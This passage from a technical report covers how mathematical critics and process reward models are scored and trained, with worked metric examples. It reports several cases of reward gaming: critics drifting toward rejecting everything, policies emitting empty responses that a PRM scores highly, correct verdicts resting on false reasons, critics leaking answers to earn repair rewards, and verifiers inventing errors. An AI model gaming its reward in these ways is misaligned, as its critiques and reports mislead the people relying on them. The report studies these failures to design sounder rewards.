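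A baseline can also be too strict. Pandit and colleagues say that a random guesser has 50 per cent accuracy on both classes, and hence a balanced F1 of 50 per cent. That is right for a yes-or-no verdict but too high for locating the first error. A *Hard2Verify* solution has about nine steps, so a critic that tossed a coin to decide whether to object, and then picked a step at random, would locate only about 5 per cent of first errors and have a balanced F1 of roughly 10 per cent. They describe a PRM that scored 37 per cent on this task as well below random guessing, but it was well above it.

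### When every step has a label

Tests such as *Hard2Verify* label every step, so researchers can score all of a critic's objections and not only the earliest. Barkallah and colleagues compare the steps the critic flags with the steps labeled wrong. Step-level precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and step-level recall is the share of wrong steps that the critic flags. They pool the steps of all proofs before dividing, so a long proof with many wrong steps affects the scores more than a short one.

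Two more measures apply to whole proofs. Coverage is the share of faulty proofs in which the critic flags every wrong step. False errors per proof is the average number of correct steps the critic flags, across all proofs, including those with no errors. If steps 4, 7 and 8 of a proof are wrong and a critic flags 3, 4 and 7, its precision and recall on that proof are both two thirds. Step 3 counts as one false error, and the proof does not count toward coverage because the critic missed step 8.

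The number of false errors roughly measures how much of a reader's time the critic wastes. A verdict on the whole proof does not show this, because a correct proof is rejected whether the critic raises one false objection or ten. Barkallah and colleagues compared their method, which rewrites a proof as self-contained modules and checks each one, with a model that judged the original proof directly. After eight runs of each, their method had flagged 28 per cent fewer sound steps per proof, although its verdicts on whole proofs were not consistently more precise.

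Step-level recall depends heavily on whether steps that inherit an earlier mistake are labeled wrong, as they are in *Hard2Verify*. If a solution has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and a mistake in step 4 affects every later step, then steps 4 to 9 all count as wrong. A critic that reports only step 4 has a recall of one sixth, even though it found the only mistake that needs correcting.

Incomplete labels distort precision too. Barkallah and colleagues also built a test from published papers, with labels only for errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. If a critic finds a genuine error that nobody has reported, the scoring counts it as false. The measured number of false errors is therefore an upper limit on the true number, and the measured precision is a lower limit on the true precision.

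### Why the share of faulty work matters

Error accuracy and clean accuracy do not depend on how many solutions in a test are faulty, so they are convenient for comparing critics across tests. The share of a critic's flags that are correct does depend on it. For example, if a critic has an error accuracy of 0.80 and a clean accuracy of 0.95, and only its exact hits and its flags on clean work are counted, about 94% of those flags are correct when half the solutions are faulty, but only 64% are correct when a tenth are.

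| 1,000 solutions | Exact hits on faulty work | Flags on clean work | Share of these flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are faulty | 500 × 0.80 = 400 | 500 × 0.05 = 25 | 94% |
| 5% are faulty | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 950 × 0.05 ≈ 48 | 46% |

The critic's balanced F1 is 0.87 in both rows. The ratio of true flags to false ones is *a*/(1 − *b*) times the ratio of faulty solutions to clean ones. For this critic, *a*/(1 − *b*) is 16. When half the solutions are faulty, it therefore raises 16 true flags for every false one. When 5 per cent are faulty, there are 19 clean solutions for every faulty one, so false flags outnumber true ones by 19 to 16. Misplaced flags on faulty solutions would lower both percentages further.

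Balanced test sets therefore overstate how reliable a critic's flags would be on mostly sound work. So does *ProcessBench*, where 65 per cent of the solutions are faulty and about 97 per cent of the same critic's flags would be true. For 90 per cent of its flags to be true where only 5 per cent of solutions are faulty, the critic would need a clean accuracy of about 99.5 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found a similarly sharp drop in the share of correct flags from tools that check references. More than half the entries in their main test are fabricated, and about 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags on it were right. The figure would be about 16 per cent if 2 per cent of references were fabricated, which they consider realistic for conference submissions. This was the best result among the tools they had not designed alongside the test.

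The same data show how a balanced score can favour the wrong critic for a particular job. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 47.6 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5.0 per cent of real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 16.1 per cent. The harmonic mean of detection and clean accuracy is 0.88 for Claude and 0.63 for Gemini. Yet if 2 per cent of references were fabricated, only about 10 per cent of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 16 per cent of Gemini's. Claude is still the better choice for an editor who has time to check every flag and must not miss a fabrication.

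Small test sets make such forecasts uncertain. The Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench* has only 241 clean solutions, so a measured clean accuracy of 95 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 92 to 98 per cent. Over that range, the share of true flags in the second row of the table would vary from roughly one third to two thirds.

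## Training process reward models on step labels

Step labels can be used to train verifiers as well as to evaluate them. A process reward model is the simplest verifier to train, because it outputs one number per step and the step's label gives the correct value for that number. Critics that write out their reasons need a different training method, since step labels don't include reasons.

### From step scores to a predicted first error

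A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced that layer with two small layers that output a single score, and read the score at the last token of each step. The model processes text from left to right, so a step's score depends only on the problem, that step and the steps before it. One pass through a solution scores every step.

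Training reduces cross-entropy, a classification loss. For a step with label *y* (1 if sound, 0 if wrong) and score *r* between 0 and 1, the loss is −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 on a sound step and about 2.3 on a wrong one, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one from the training data, so the model did not train on steps whose correctness is debatable.

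The predicted first error is then the earliest step whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the cosine solution scores of 0.97, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out step 2. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the correct subtraction in step 1, and a threshold of 0.2 would find no error. For PRMs that output only numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest balanced F1 on the grade-school part of *ProcessBench* and applied it to the other three parts. A threshold chosen on easy problems may not be the best one for Olympiad problems.

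### PRM800K and *Let's Verify Step by Step*

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained the best-known early PRM and published its training data as PRM800K. The dataset contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered ambiguous steps, such as a poor but technically valid suggestion, and let the researchers decide later how to treat them. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on the data, they counted neutral steps as sound.

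To avoid wasting labellers' time on solutions with obvious mistakes, the OpenAI team chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the PRM. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The team retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. In a smaller simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this method to reach the same performance.

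"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its PRM by having it choose among solutions. For each of 500 held-out problems, a model generated up to 1,860 solutions, and the PRM scored each one by multiplying its step scores. The top-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. An outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a solution's final answer is right, did slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

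The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. To remove that difference, the researchers trained small models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. All these experiments measured how often the reward models chose a correct answer, which is a different skill from locating an error.

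### Rollout labels

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to that step and finishes it *K* times. The soft label is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the answer in the key. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the steps, but an eight-step solution with *K* = 8 needs 64 continuations.

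Both kinds of label measure how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can still be likely to lead there, and a correct step can be unlikely to. Suppose the problem is to count the divisors of 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, it has (3 + 1)(2 + 1)(1 + 1) = 24 divisors.

- **A wrong step marked good.** A solution states that 360 = 2² × 3² × 5, which is in fact 180. Five of eight continuations carry on and get 18. The other three multiply the factors out, correct the mistake and reach 24. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1.
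- **A sound step marked bad.** A solution gives the correct factorization, but a weak completer multiplies the exponents without adding 1 to each. All eight continuations answer 6, so both labels are 0.

Sampling more continuations per step makes a sound step less likely to be marked bad, but a wrong step more likely to be marked good. If each continuation has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a wrong step, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 after *K* continuations is 1 − 0.9<sup>*K*</sup>, which is 34 per cent for *K* = 4 and 57 per cent for *K* = 8. Using a stronger completer involves a similar trade-off, because it fails less often after sound steps but repairs more of the wrong ones.

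The accuracy of rollout labels depends on the problems. *Math-Shepherd* checked 160 steps from grade-school solutions by hand and found that 86 per cent of hard labels were right with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps were labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, which covers harder problems. Agreement was only 61 to 67 per cent across seven completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest completer was not the best.

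The computation needed for rollout labelling is easier to reduce than the errors in its labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) avoids most of the continuations. It scores a step by how much the step raises a model's probability for the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. This took 84 per cent less time than rollout labelling and generated 98 per cent less text, and the resulting PRMs scored higher on step-level tests. But the label still depends on an answer key and on how useful a step appears, so a correct step that leaves the probabilities unchanged gets a low value.

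### Human labels compared with rollout labels

In *ProcessBench*, published in December 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported that the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* had an average balanced F1 of 31.5 across the four collections. Their own 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. The two PRMs were built on different language models, so the gap could have causes other than the labels.

Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, removed that doubt by training one base model on four sets of labels. Two were the published *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K datasets. They made the other two by labeling the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by having a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step.

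| Source of step labels | Solutions | Error accuracy, Omni-MATH | Clean accuracy, Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1, four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, new data | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human labellers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

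The human labels gave the best result with the fewest solutions. They also transferred well to the harder problems in Omni-MATH, even though every problem in PRM800K comes from the MATH collection. On grade-school problems, however, the new rollout labels came first, with 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. This fits the idea that rollout labels are reliable where the completer rarely fails.

The second row shows a PRM that misses most errors and also rejects almost half of the error-free solutions. Labels that mark sound steps as bad on difficult problems could produce this pattern. This mislabeling cannot fully explain the weakness of rollout labels, though, because the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data passed nearly every solution.

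The ranking almost reversed when the same four PRMs were used to choose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels came first, with right answers on 65.9 per cent of problems on average, while the one trained on human labels scored 64.9. None of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues explain that such tests grade only the final answer, so a PRM is not penalised for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. They also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that these models had learned to judge answers more than reasoning. The *Math-Shepherd* team had also tested PRMs by the answers they selected, which explains how they could report in 2023 that their automatic labels beat PRM800K.

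### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Rollouts and a model judge make different kinds of mistake, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a solution for training only when both methods placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this subset did far better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

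A calculation with invented figures shows why agreement helps. An eight-step solution has nine possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose the judge is right 70 per cent of the time and rollouts 50 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the eight wrong labels. They agree on the right label in 35 per cent of cases and on a wrong one in about 2 per cent. The filter keeps these 37 per cent of solutions, and about 95 per cent of their labels are right. Real mistakes are less independent, because both methods can fail on the same hard step. The filter also probably discards many of the difficult cases that are most useful for training a PRM.

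Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, perhaps because the noise hid any difference. After the researchers filtered a larger set from 3 million solutions to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better. A soft label of 3/8 on a correct step mainly reflects the difficulty of the rest of the problem, so a PRM trained to predict it does not learn whether the step is correct.

The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an average balanced F1 of 73.5, against 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K. On Omni-MATH it located 55.2 per cent of first errors and accepted 83.0 per cent of error-free solutions. Almost all of its gain over the PRM800K model came from locating more first errors. It also chose answers better than a majority vote on all seven test sets that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, used for the release. On *ProcessBench* it beat GPT-4o but not o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning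 model that scored 87.9. PRMs do much worse on the newer solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Xie and colleagues try to correct the labels of doubtful solutions instead of discarding the solutions. A small judge model first checks whether each continuation that reached the right answer has a later step that explicitly corrects the step under review. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure. In the example of 360, the three continuations that repaired the factorization would now count as failures, and the false step would be marked bad.

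Correct steps mislabeled as bad can't be detected this way, because a continuation can fail through an error in the step or an error by the completer. Xie and colleagues handle these cases during training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels, use it to score the same steps, and replace any label that differs from the new score by more than a set amount. They then retrain on the revised labels and repeat the process.

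This second stage assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that little noise remains after the first stage. But in their own check, 31 per cent of the corrected labels from the completer and judge they used still disagreed with human labels. A PRM that revises its own training data could also reinforce its mistakes. Even so, average balanced F1 rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 57.4 after both stages, and each stage contributed about half of the gain.

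The noise-aware PRM's final score is almost the same as that of the PRM trained on PRM800K, but the two behave differently on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the noise-aware PRM has an error accuracy of 32.9 per cent and a clean accuracy of 61.9 per cent, compared with 29.8 and 86.1 per cent for the PRM800K model. If half the solutions were faulty, the PRM800K model would correctly locate the first error in about two solutions for every clean solution it flagged, while the noise-aware PRM would do so in fewer than one.

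### Learning from final answers alone

Rollouts use the answer key many times for each solution. Another approach uses it once, to mark the whole solution right or wrong, and the PRM has to learn from that mark which step was responsible. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. After each step, its PRM estimates the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that an error has occurred so far. A formula combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution, which is compared with the mark during training.

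Combining the estimates by taking their maximum failed because the text up to the last step contains the whole solution, so the PRM could satisfy the training objective by making a meaningful estimate there and trivial ones everywhere else. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average. Each estimate gets a weight proportional to exp(*p<sub>t</sub>*/*α*), so high estimates count for more but every step has some influence. A smaller *α* brings the combined probability closer to the maximum. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, it is 0.65 when *α* is 1 and 0.89 when *α* is 0.2.

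With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the method reached an average balanced F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for rollout labels on the same solutions. The researchers chose *α* on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, which may slightly inflate the method's score there. The method scored only 19.9 on Omni-MATH, and the researchers acknowledge that it still trails PRMs trained on human step labels.

### Learning without labels or an answer key

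In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model without step labels or final answers. They take the training signal from the probabilities that a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to the symbols "+" and "−" after each step. To score step 4 as the first error, for example, they put a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after step 4, then add up the log-probabilities of those symbols. The position with the highest total is the most plausible first error according to the model.

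They do this for about 13 solutions joined into one long text, so that the earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM, a modified copy of the same model, then learns to propose positions with a high joint score. The joint score can also be high when every solution has the same label, such as "no error", so the researchers subtract a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of a batch is marked as wrong at the first step or as free of errors.

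| Results on *ProcessBench* | Error accuracy, MATH | Clean accuracy, MATH | Error accuracy, Omni-MATH | Clean accuracy, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 14B model, one solution at a time | 33% | 61% | 19% | 44% |
| Unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues | 41% | 72% | 34% | 48% |
| Noise-aware PRM of Xie and colleagues | 55.2% | 79.8% | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 48.0% | 90.1% | 29.8% | 86.1% |
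| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 90.4% | 55.2% | 83.0% |

The unsupervised PRM clearly improves on the model it came from, but it rejects more than half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that it may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors, and argue that this matters less in other uses. To compare it with a supervised PRM built in the same way, they trained Qwen2.5-7B using each as the only reward. With the supervised PRM, the model was producing empty or very short responses by about the thirtieth round of training, which the PRM scored highly. With the unsupervised PRM, the failure was milder and came later, at around the hundredth round, when the model began to stop after a single sensible step.

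### What human step labels still add

The strong result of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B shows that a PRM can do well when trained on labels from rollouts and a large model judge. But the model learned from several times as many solutions as PRM800K contains, so its result does not show that human labels have become useless. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether human labels still help in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, by adding and removing them while keeping the method the same.

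Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability *α<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that the step introduces an error into previously valid reasoning, and the repair probability *β<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If *g<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then *g<sub>t</sub>* = *g*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(1 − *α<sub>t</sub>*) + (1 − *g*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)*β<sub>t</sub>*. For example, if *g* is 0.95 before a bad step with a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, *g* falls to about 0.10. If the next step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, *g* returns to about 0.81. The predicted first error is the earliest step at which *g* drops below 0.5, whether or not a later step repairs it.

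Since each value depends on the one before, a label on the final state also affects what the model learns about earlier steps. Gan and colleagues could therefore combine a fifth of PRM800K, which has human step labels, with a larger set of solutions marked only as right or wrong. Average balanced F1 on *ProcessBench* was 65.8 with both kinds of label, 58.3 with the step labels alone and 56.2 with the right-or-wrong marks alone. Adding the step labels to the marks thus raised F1 by 9.6 points, but it improved the PRM's results by only 0.2 points when it had to choose the best of several solutions, so the step labels mostly helped it locate errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B still had a higher average F1 in the same tests, at 70.5.

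The right-or-wrong marks in that experiment were better than those from an answer key alone, because a model had ranked the solutions and removed doubtful ones. Jia and colleagues also found that the quality of such marks matters. In one experiment they discarded the error positions in PRM800K and kept only whether each solution contained an error. With *α* set to 0.2, their method came close to a PRM trained on the full step labels. Outcome training may therefore be weak largely because the answer key marks some flawed solutions as right, and less because the error positions are missing. The marks in this experiment still came from people who had read the solutions step by step.

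## Training critics to report real errors and no others

A critic writes an argument, but a step label gives only the argument's correct conclusion, the number of the first wrong step. Developers therefore usually train critics in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example critiques. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own critiques, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The second stage needs no examples of good critiques, but the critic learns whatever earns the reward, including habits the developers did not want.

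### How the reward decides when a critic objects

The calculation at the start of the report used separate rewards for true flags, false flags and silence. Training on first-error labels is usually simpler, with a reward of 1 for the exact label and 0 for any other answer. The critic then does best by giving the most probable answer. Suppose it gives "no error" a probability of 0.30 and three suspicious steps 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. It should answer "no error", even though an error is 70 per cent likely. Uncertainty about where the error is therefore leads to under-flagging. Partial credit for flagging the wrong step in a faulty solution could change the best answer. If such a flag earned *d*, flagging one of the two likelier steps would have an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.45*d*, which exceeds 0.30 when *d* is above about 0.11. But the critic would then also be rewarded for flagging sound steps.

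The mix of solutions in the training data also affects how often a critic rejects solutions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, rewarded a critic only for its final verdict, "true" or "false". About 75 per cent of the solutions in one training run were wrong, so the critic could get three quarters of the available reward by rejecting everything, and it quickly moved towards doing so. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

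Training data for critics can easily contain far more wrong solutions than right ones, because models get most of their attempts at hard problems wrong. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two remedies. The first divides the reward for a correct verdict by the share of solutions in that class. If a share *q* of all solutions is right, and the critic gives a solution a probability *p* of being right, accepting it earns more reward on average than rejecting it when *p*/*q* > (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p* > *q*. When only 20 per cent of solutions are right, the threshold for accepting one is therefore 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under an unweighted reward. This weighting raised the accuracy of verdicts on a balanced test from 74.9 to 77.4 per cent. The second remedy, keeping one right and one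 wrong solution for each problem, raised it to 78.6 per cent.

### DeepCritic

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the two-stage method to first-error labels. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model whose critiques tended to repeat a step's reasoning and then approve it. To get better examples, they had the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions from PRM800K.

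1. The large model saw the whole solution but critiqued one step at a time, stopping at the first wrong step.
2. It then examined each step again, either by a different method or by looking for flaws in its first critique. The researchers sampled 16 of these second critiques per step and picked one at random from those that agreed with the human label.
3. They kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the labels on all its steps.
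4. The model merged the two critiques of each step into one continuous text, including any change of mind.

This produced about 4,500 long critiques for the small model to imitate. The large model's first critiques had wrongly approved 565 of the 4,100 faulty steps and wrongly rejected 738 of the 23,706 sound ones, so the examples include corrections of both kinds of mistake. About 85 per cent of the steps are sound, but because each critique stops at the first wrong step, these counts imply that roughly nine in ten of the solutions are faulty.

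In the reinforcement learning stage, the small model wrote eight critiques of each solution. A critique received a reward of 1 if it ended with the correct label and 0 otherwise, and training favoured critiques that scored above the average for their group of eight. The researchers trained one version on 40,700 solutions from PRM800K and another on 14,200 solutions with rollout labels. In the rollout labels, a step counted as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded.

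| Stage of training | Error accuracy, GSM8K | Clean accuracy, GSM8K | Error accuracy, Omni-MATH | Clean accuracy, Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1, four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 29.0% | 82.4% | 15.4% | 80.9% | 32.7 |
| After supervised training | 43.5% | 92.7% | 30.2% | 75.1% | 52.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, rollout labels | 56.5% | 94.3% | 45.8% | 64.3% | 61.9 |
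| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 60.9% | 94.3% | 48.0% | 71.0% | 66.3 |

On grade-school problems, training improved accuracy on both faulty and clean solutions. On the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the version trained on human labels located three times as many first errors as the original model, but it also flagged 29 per cent of clean solutions, up from 19. Its objections were still more reliable than the original model's. If half the solutions were faulty, it would locate about 1.7 first errors for every clean solution it flagged, compared with 0.8 for the original. The shortage of clean solutions among the training examples may have contributed to the over-flagging, since accuracy on clean Omni-MATH solutions had already fallen after supervised training.

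DeepCritic writes out its reasons, but it is worse at finding errors than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best process reward model of its size. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a higher average balanced F1 and is ahead on both accuracies on Omni-MATH. DeepCritic's reasons are useful for repair. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used DeepCritic's critiques to revise its solutions to 500 competition problems, 4.6 per cent of the answers changed from wrong to right and 1.4 per cent from right to wrong. Critiques from the untrained model did more harm than good, changing 0.8 per cent from wrong to right and 2.6 per cent from right to wrong.

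In a later system, training also shifted a critic from flagging too few errors towards flagging too many. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a single model to solve problems and judge its own steps as it goes. After supervised training, the model caught only 11.4 per cent of its wrong answers, and it flagged 4 per cent of all its answers when 29 per cent were wrong. A reward for accurate self-criticism raised the flagged share of answers to 21 per cent. The flagged share of steps rose from 11 to 23 per cent, above the 19 per cent that were actually wrong.

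### Correct verdicts with false reasons

DeepCritic's reward depends only on the number at the end of the critique, so a false reason doesn't lower it. The *DeepCritic* paper opens with an example of this problem, which the researchers apparently didn't notice. The task is to find the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. The solution calls the first integer *x*, writes the sum as 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper treats this claim as the error, and DeepCritic flags the step, arguing incorrectly that *y* only has to be even.

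But the claim is true. Because *x* is even, *y*² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, which happens only when *y* is 2 more than a multiple of 4. The smallest case is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where *y* is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. DeepCritic could validly have objected that the solution does not justify the claim, but it rejected a true statement instead. An exact-match reward would have given this critique full marks.

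Critiques that reach the right verdict with unsound reasoning are common even in data filtered for correct verdicts. Yang, Guo and colleagues generated example critiques with a model that could see the correct answer, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. When they checked samples of 30 by hand, the content was sound in 80.0 per cent of the critiques in one sample and 76.7 per cent in another. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. Supervised training raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter critic's verdicts on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent. Yet when the solver revised its work using the trained critic's critiques, it got 15.0 per cent of the problems right, against 14.5 per cent with critiques from the untrained model. Many correct verdicts came from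 superficial or flawed reasoning, and the advice was often vague.

Exact step labels make lucky guesses rarer, but they do not prevent mistakes like the one DeepCritic made when it correctly found the suspicious step but misjudged what was wrong with it.

### Rewarding the effect of criticism

A critic that explains an error correctly should help a solver repair it, so Tang and colleagues added a second reward. When the critic correctly rejected a wrong solution, the solver used the critique to rewrite the solution eight times, and the second reward was the share of rewrites that reached the right answer. The critic was trained for 600 steps with the verdict reward alone, then for 300 with both rewards. The solver's accuracy on AIME 2025 after revision was then 21.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent when the last 300 steps used the verdict reward alone, so the repair reward added 1.6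 points.

Their critics also learned to locate errors without step labels. On *ProcessBench*, average balanced F1 rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for a critic based on a general model and from 68.8 to 77.1 for one based on a reasoning model. A separate model extracted the step numbers from the critiques.

A critic can also exploit a repair reward by solving the problem and revealing the answer. The solver can then copy the answer without learning anything about its mistake. Tang and colleagues filtered their supervised training data to remove critiques that might reveal the answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues told a reasoning model they used for comparison to stop at the first error, but it often continued to the correct answer.

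Rewarding a critic only for repairs also fails to teach it when to object. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested three rewards based on the revised answer, and none taught critics to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones effectively. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. Others became aggressive, which helped the solver correct more wrong answers but risked spoiling more right ones. The paper proposes rewarding correct verdicts first, then adding the repair reward while keeping the one for verdicts.

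*ReCrit* addresses the same balance by training the model that receives the criticism. It picks the criticism at random from templates that oppose, support or merely question an answer, so the model can't tell from the tone whether the answer is right.

Its rewards are 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for making a right one wrong. Suppose a model thinks its answer is right with probability *p*, and that a revision would always make a right answer wrong and would correct a wrong one half the time. The expected reward is 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) for keeping the answer and 0.45(1 − *p*) − *p* for revising it, so revising is better only when *p* is below about 26 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, revising would be better whenever *p* was below about 33 per cent. The unequal rewards thus make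 the model somewhat more reluctant to give up an answer.

In tests on chemistry, biology and earth science questions, a reward for the final answer alone barely changed how much a 9-billion-parameter model gained from criticism. With separate rewards for the four outcomes, the net gain was 4.21 percentage points, and it reached 6.43 after the researchers adjusted the weights and concentrated training on the second answer. Adding a separate model to reconsider the candidate answers brought the full system's gain to 8.97 points. This raised corrections from 8.11 to 13.54 per cent of questions, but also raised spoiled answers from 1.68 to 4.58 per cent. Increasing the penalty for staying wrong from zero to 0.1 led to more corrections, but increasing it to 0.4 sharply reduced them and led the model to spoil more right answers.

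### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so Shao and colleagues needed a reward based on the criticism itself. They collected 17,503 contest proof problems, had a model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fatally flawed one received 0. The verifier had to summarize the problems it found in a proof and then score it. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the verifier's, the score reward is *R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. A format reward, *R*<sub>format</sub>, is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

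The score reward encourages an uncertain verifier to choose the middle score. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 to the scores 0, 0.5 and 1. Its expected reward is 0.625 for answering 0.5, 0.525 for answering 1 and 0.475 for answering 0, even though 0.5 is the least likely score to be right. An exact-match reward would favour answering 1.

The more serious weakness, as described at the start of the report, was that invented errors cost the verifier nothing. To close this loophole, mathematicians rated the analyses of an early verifier on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers then trained a meta-verifier to reproduce these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, *R*<sub>meta</sub>, became the third factor in the verifier's reward:

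*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

The table applies the formula to invented responses in the correct format, for a proof that the mathematicians scored 0.

| Verifier's response | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Reward without meta-verifier | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with the real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with an invented error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
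| Score 0.5, with the real error described as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score 1, with no error reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula multiplies the factors, so a verifier cannot make up for invented errors with an accurate score. If the formula added them, the response in the second row would still earn part of the reward.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier learned to give better reasons without becoming more lenient. But the ratings came from the trained meta-verifier, whose ratings had also served as the reward. The average would rise even if the verifier had partly learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, so the increase does not show how many fewer errors the verifier invented.

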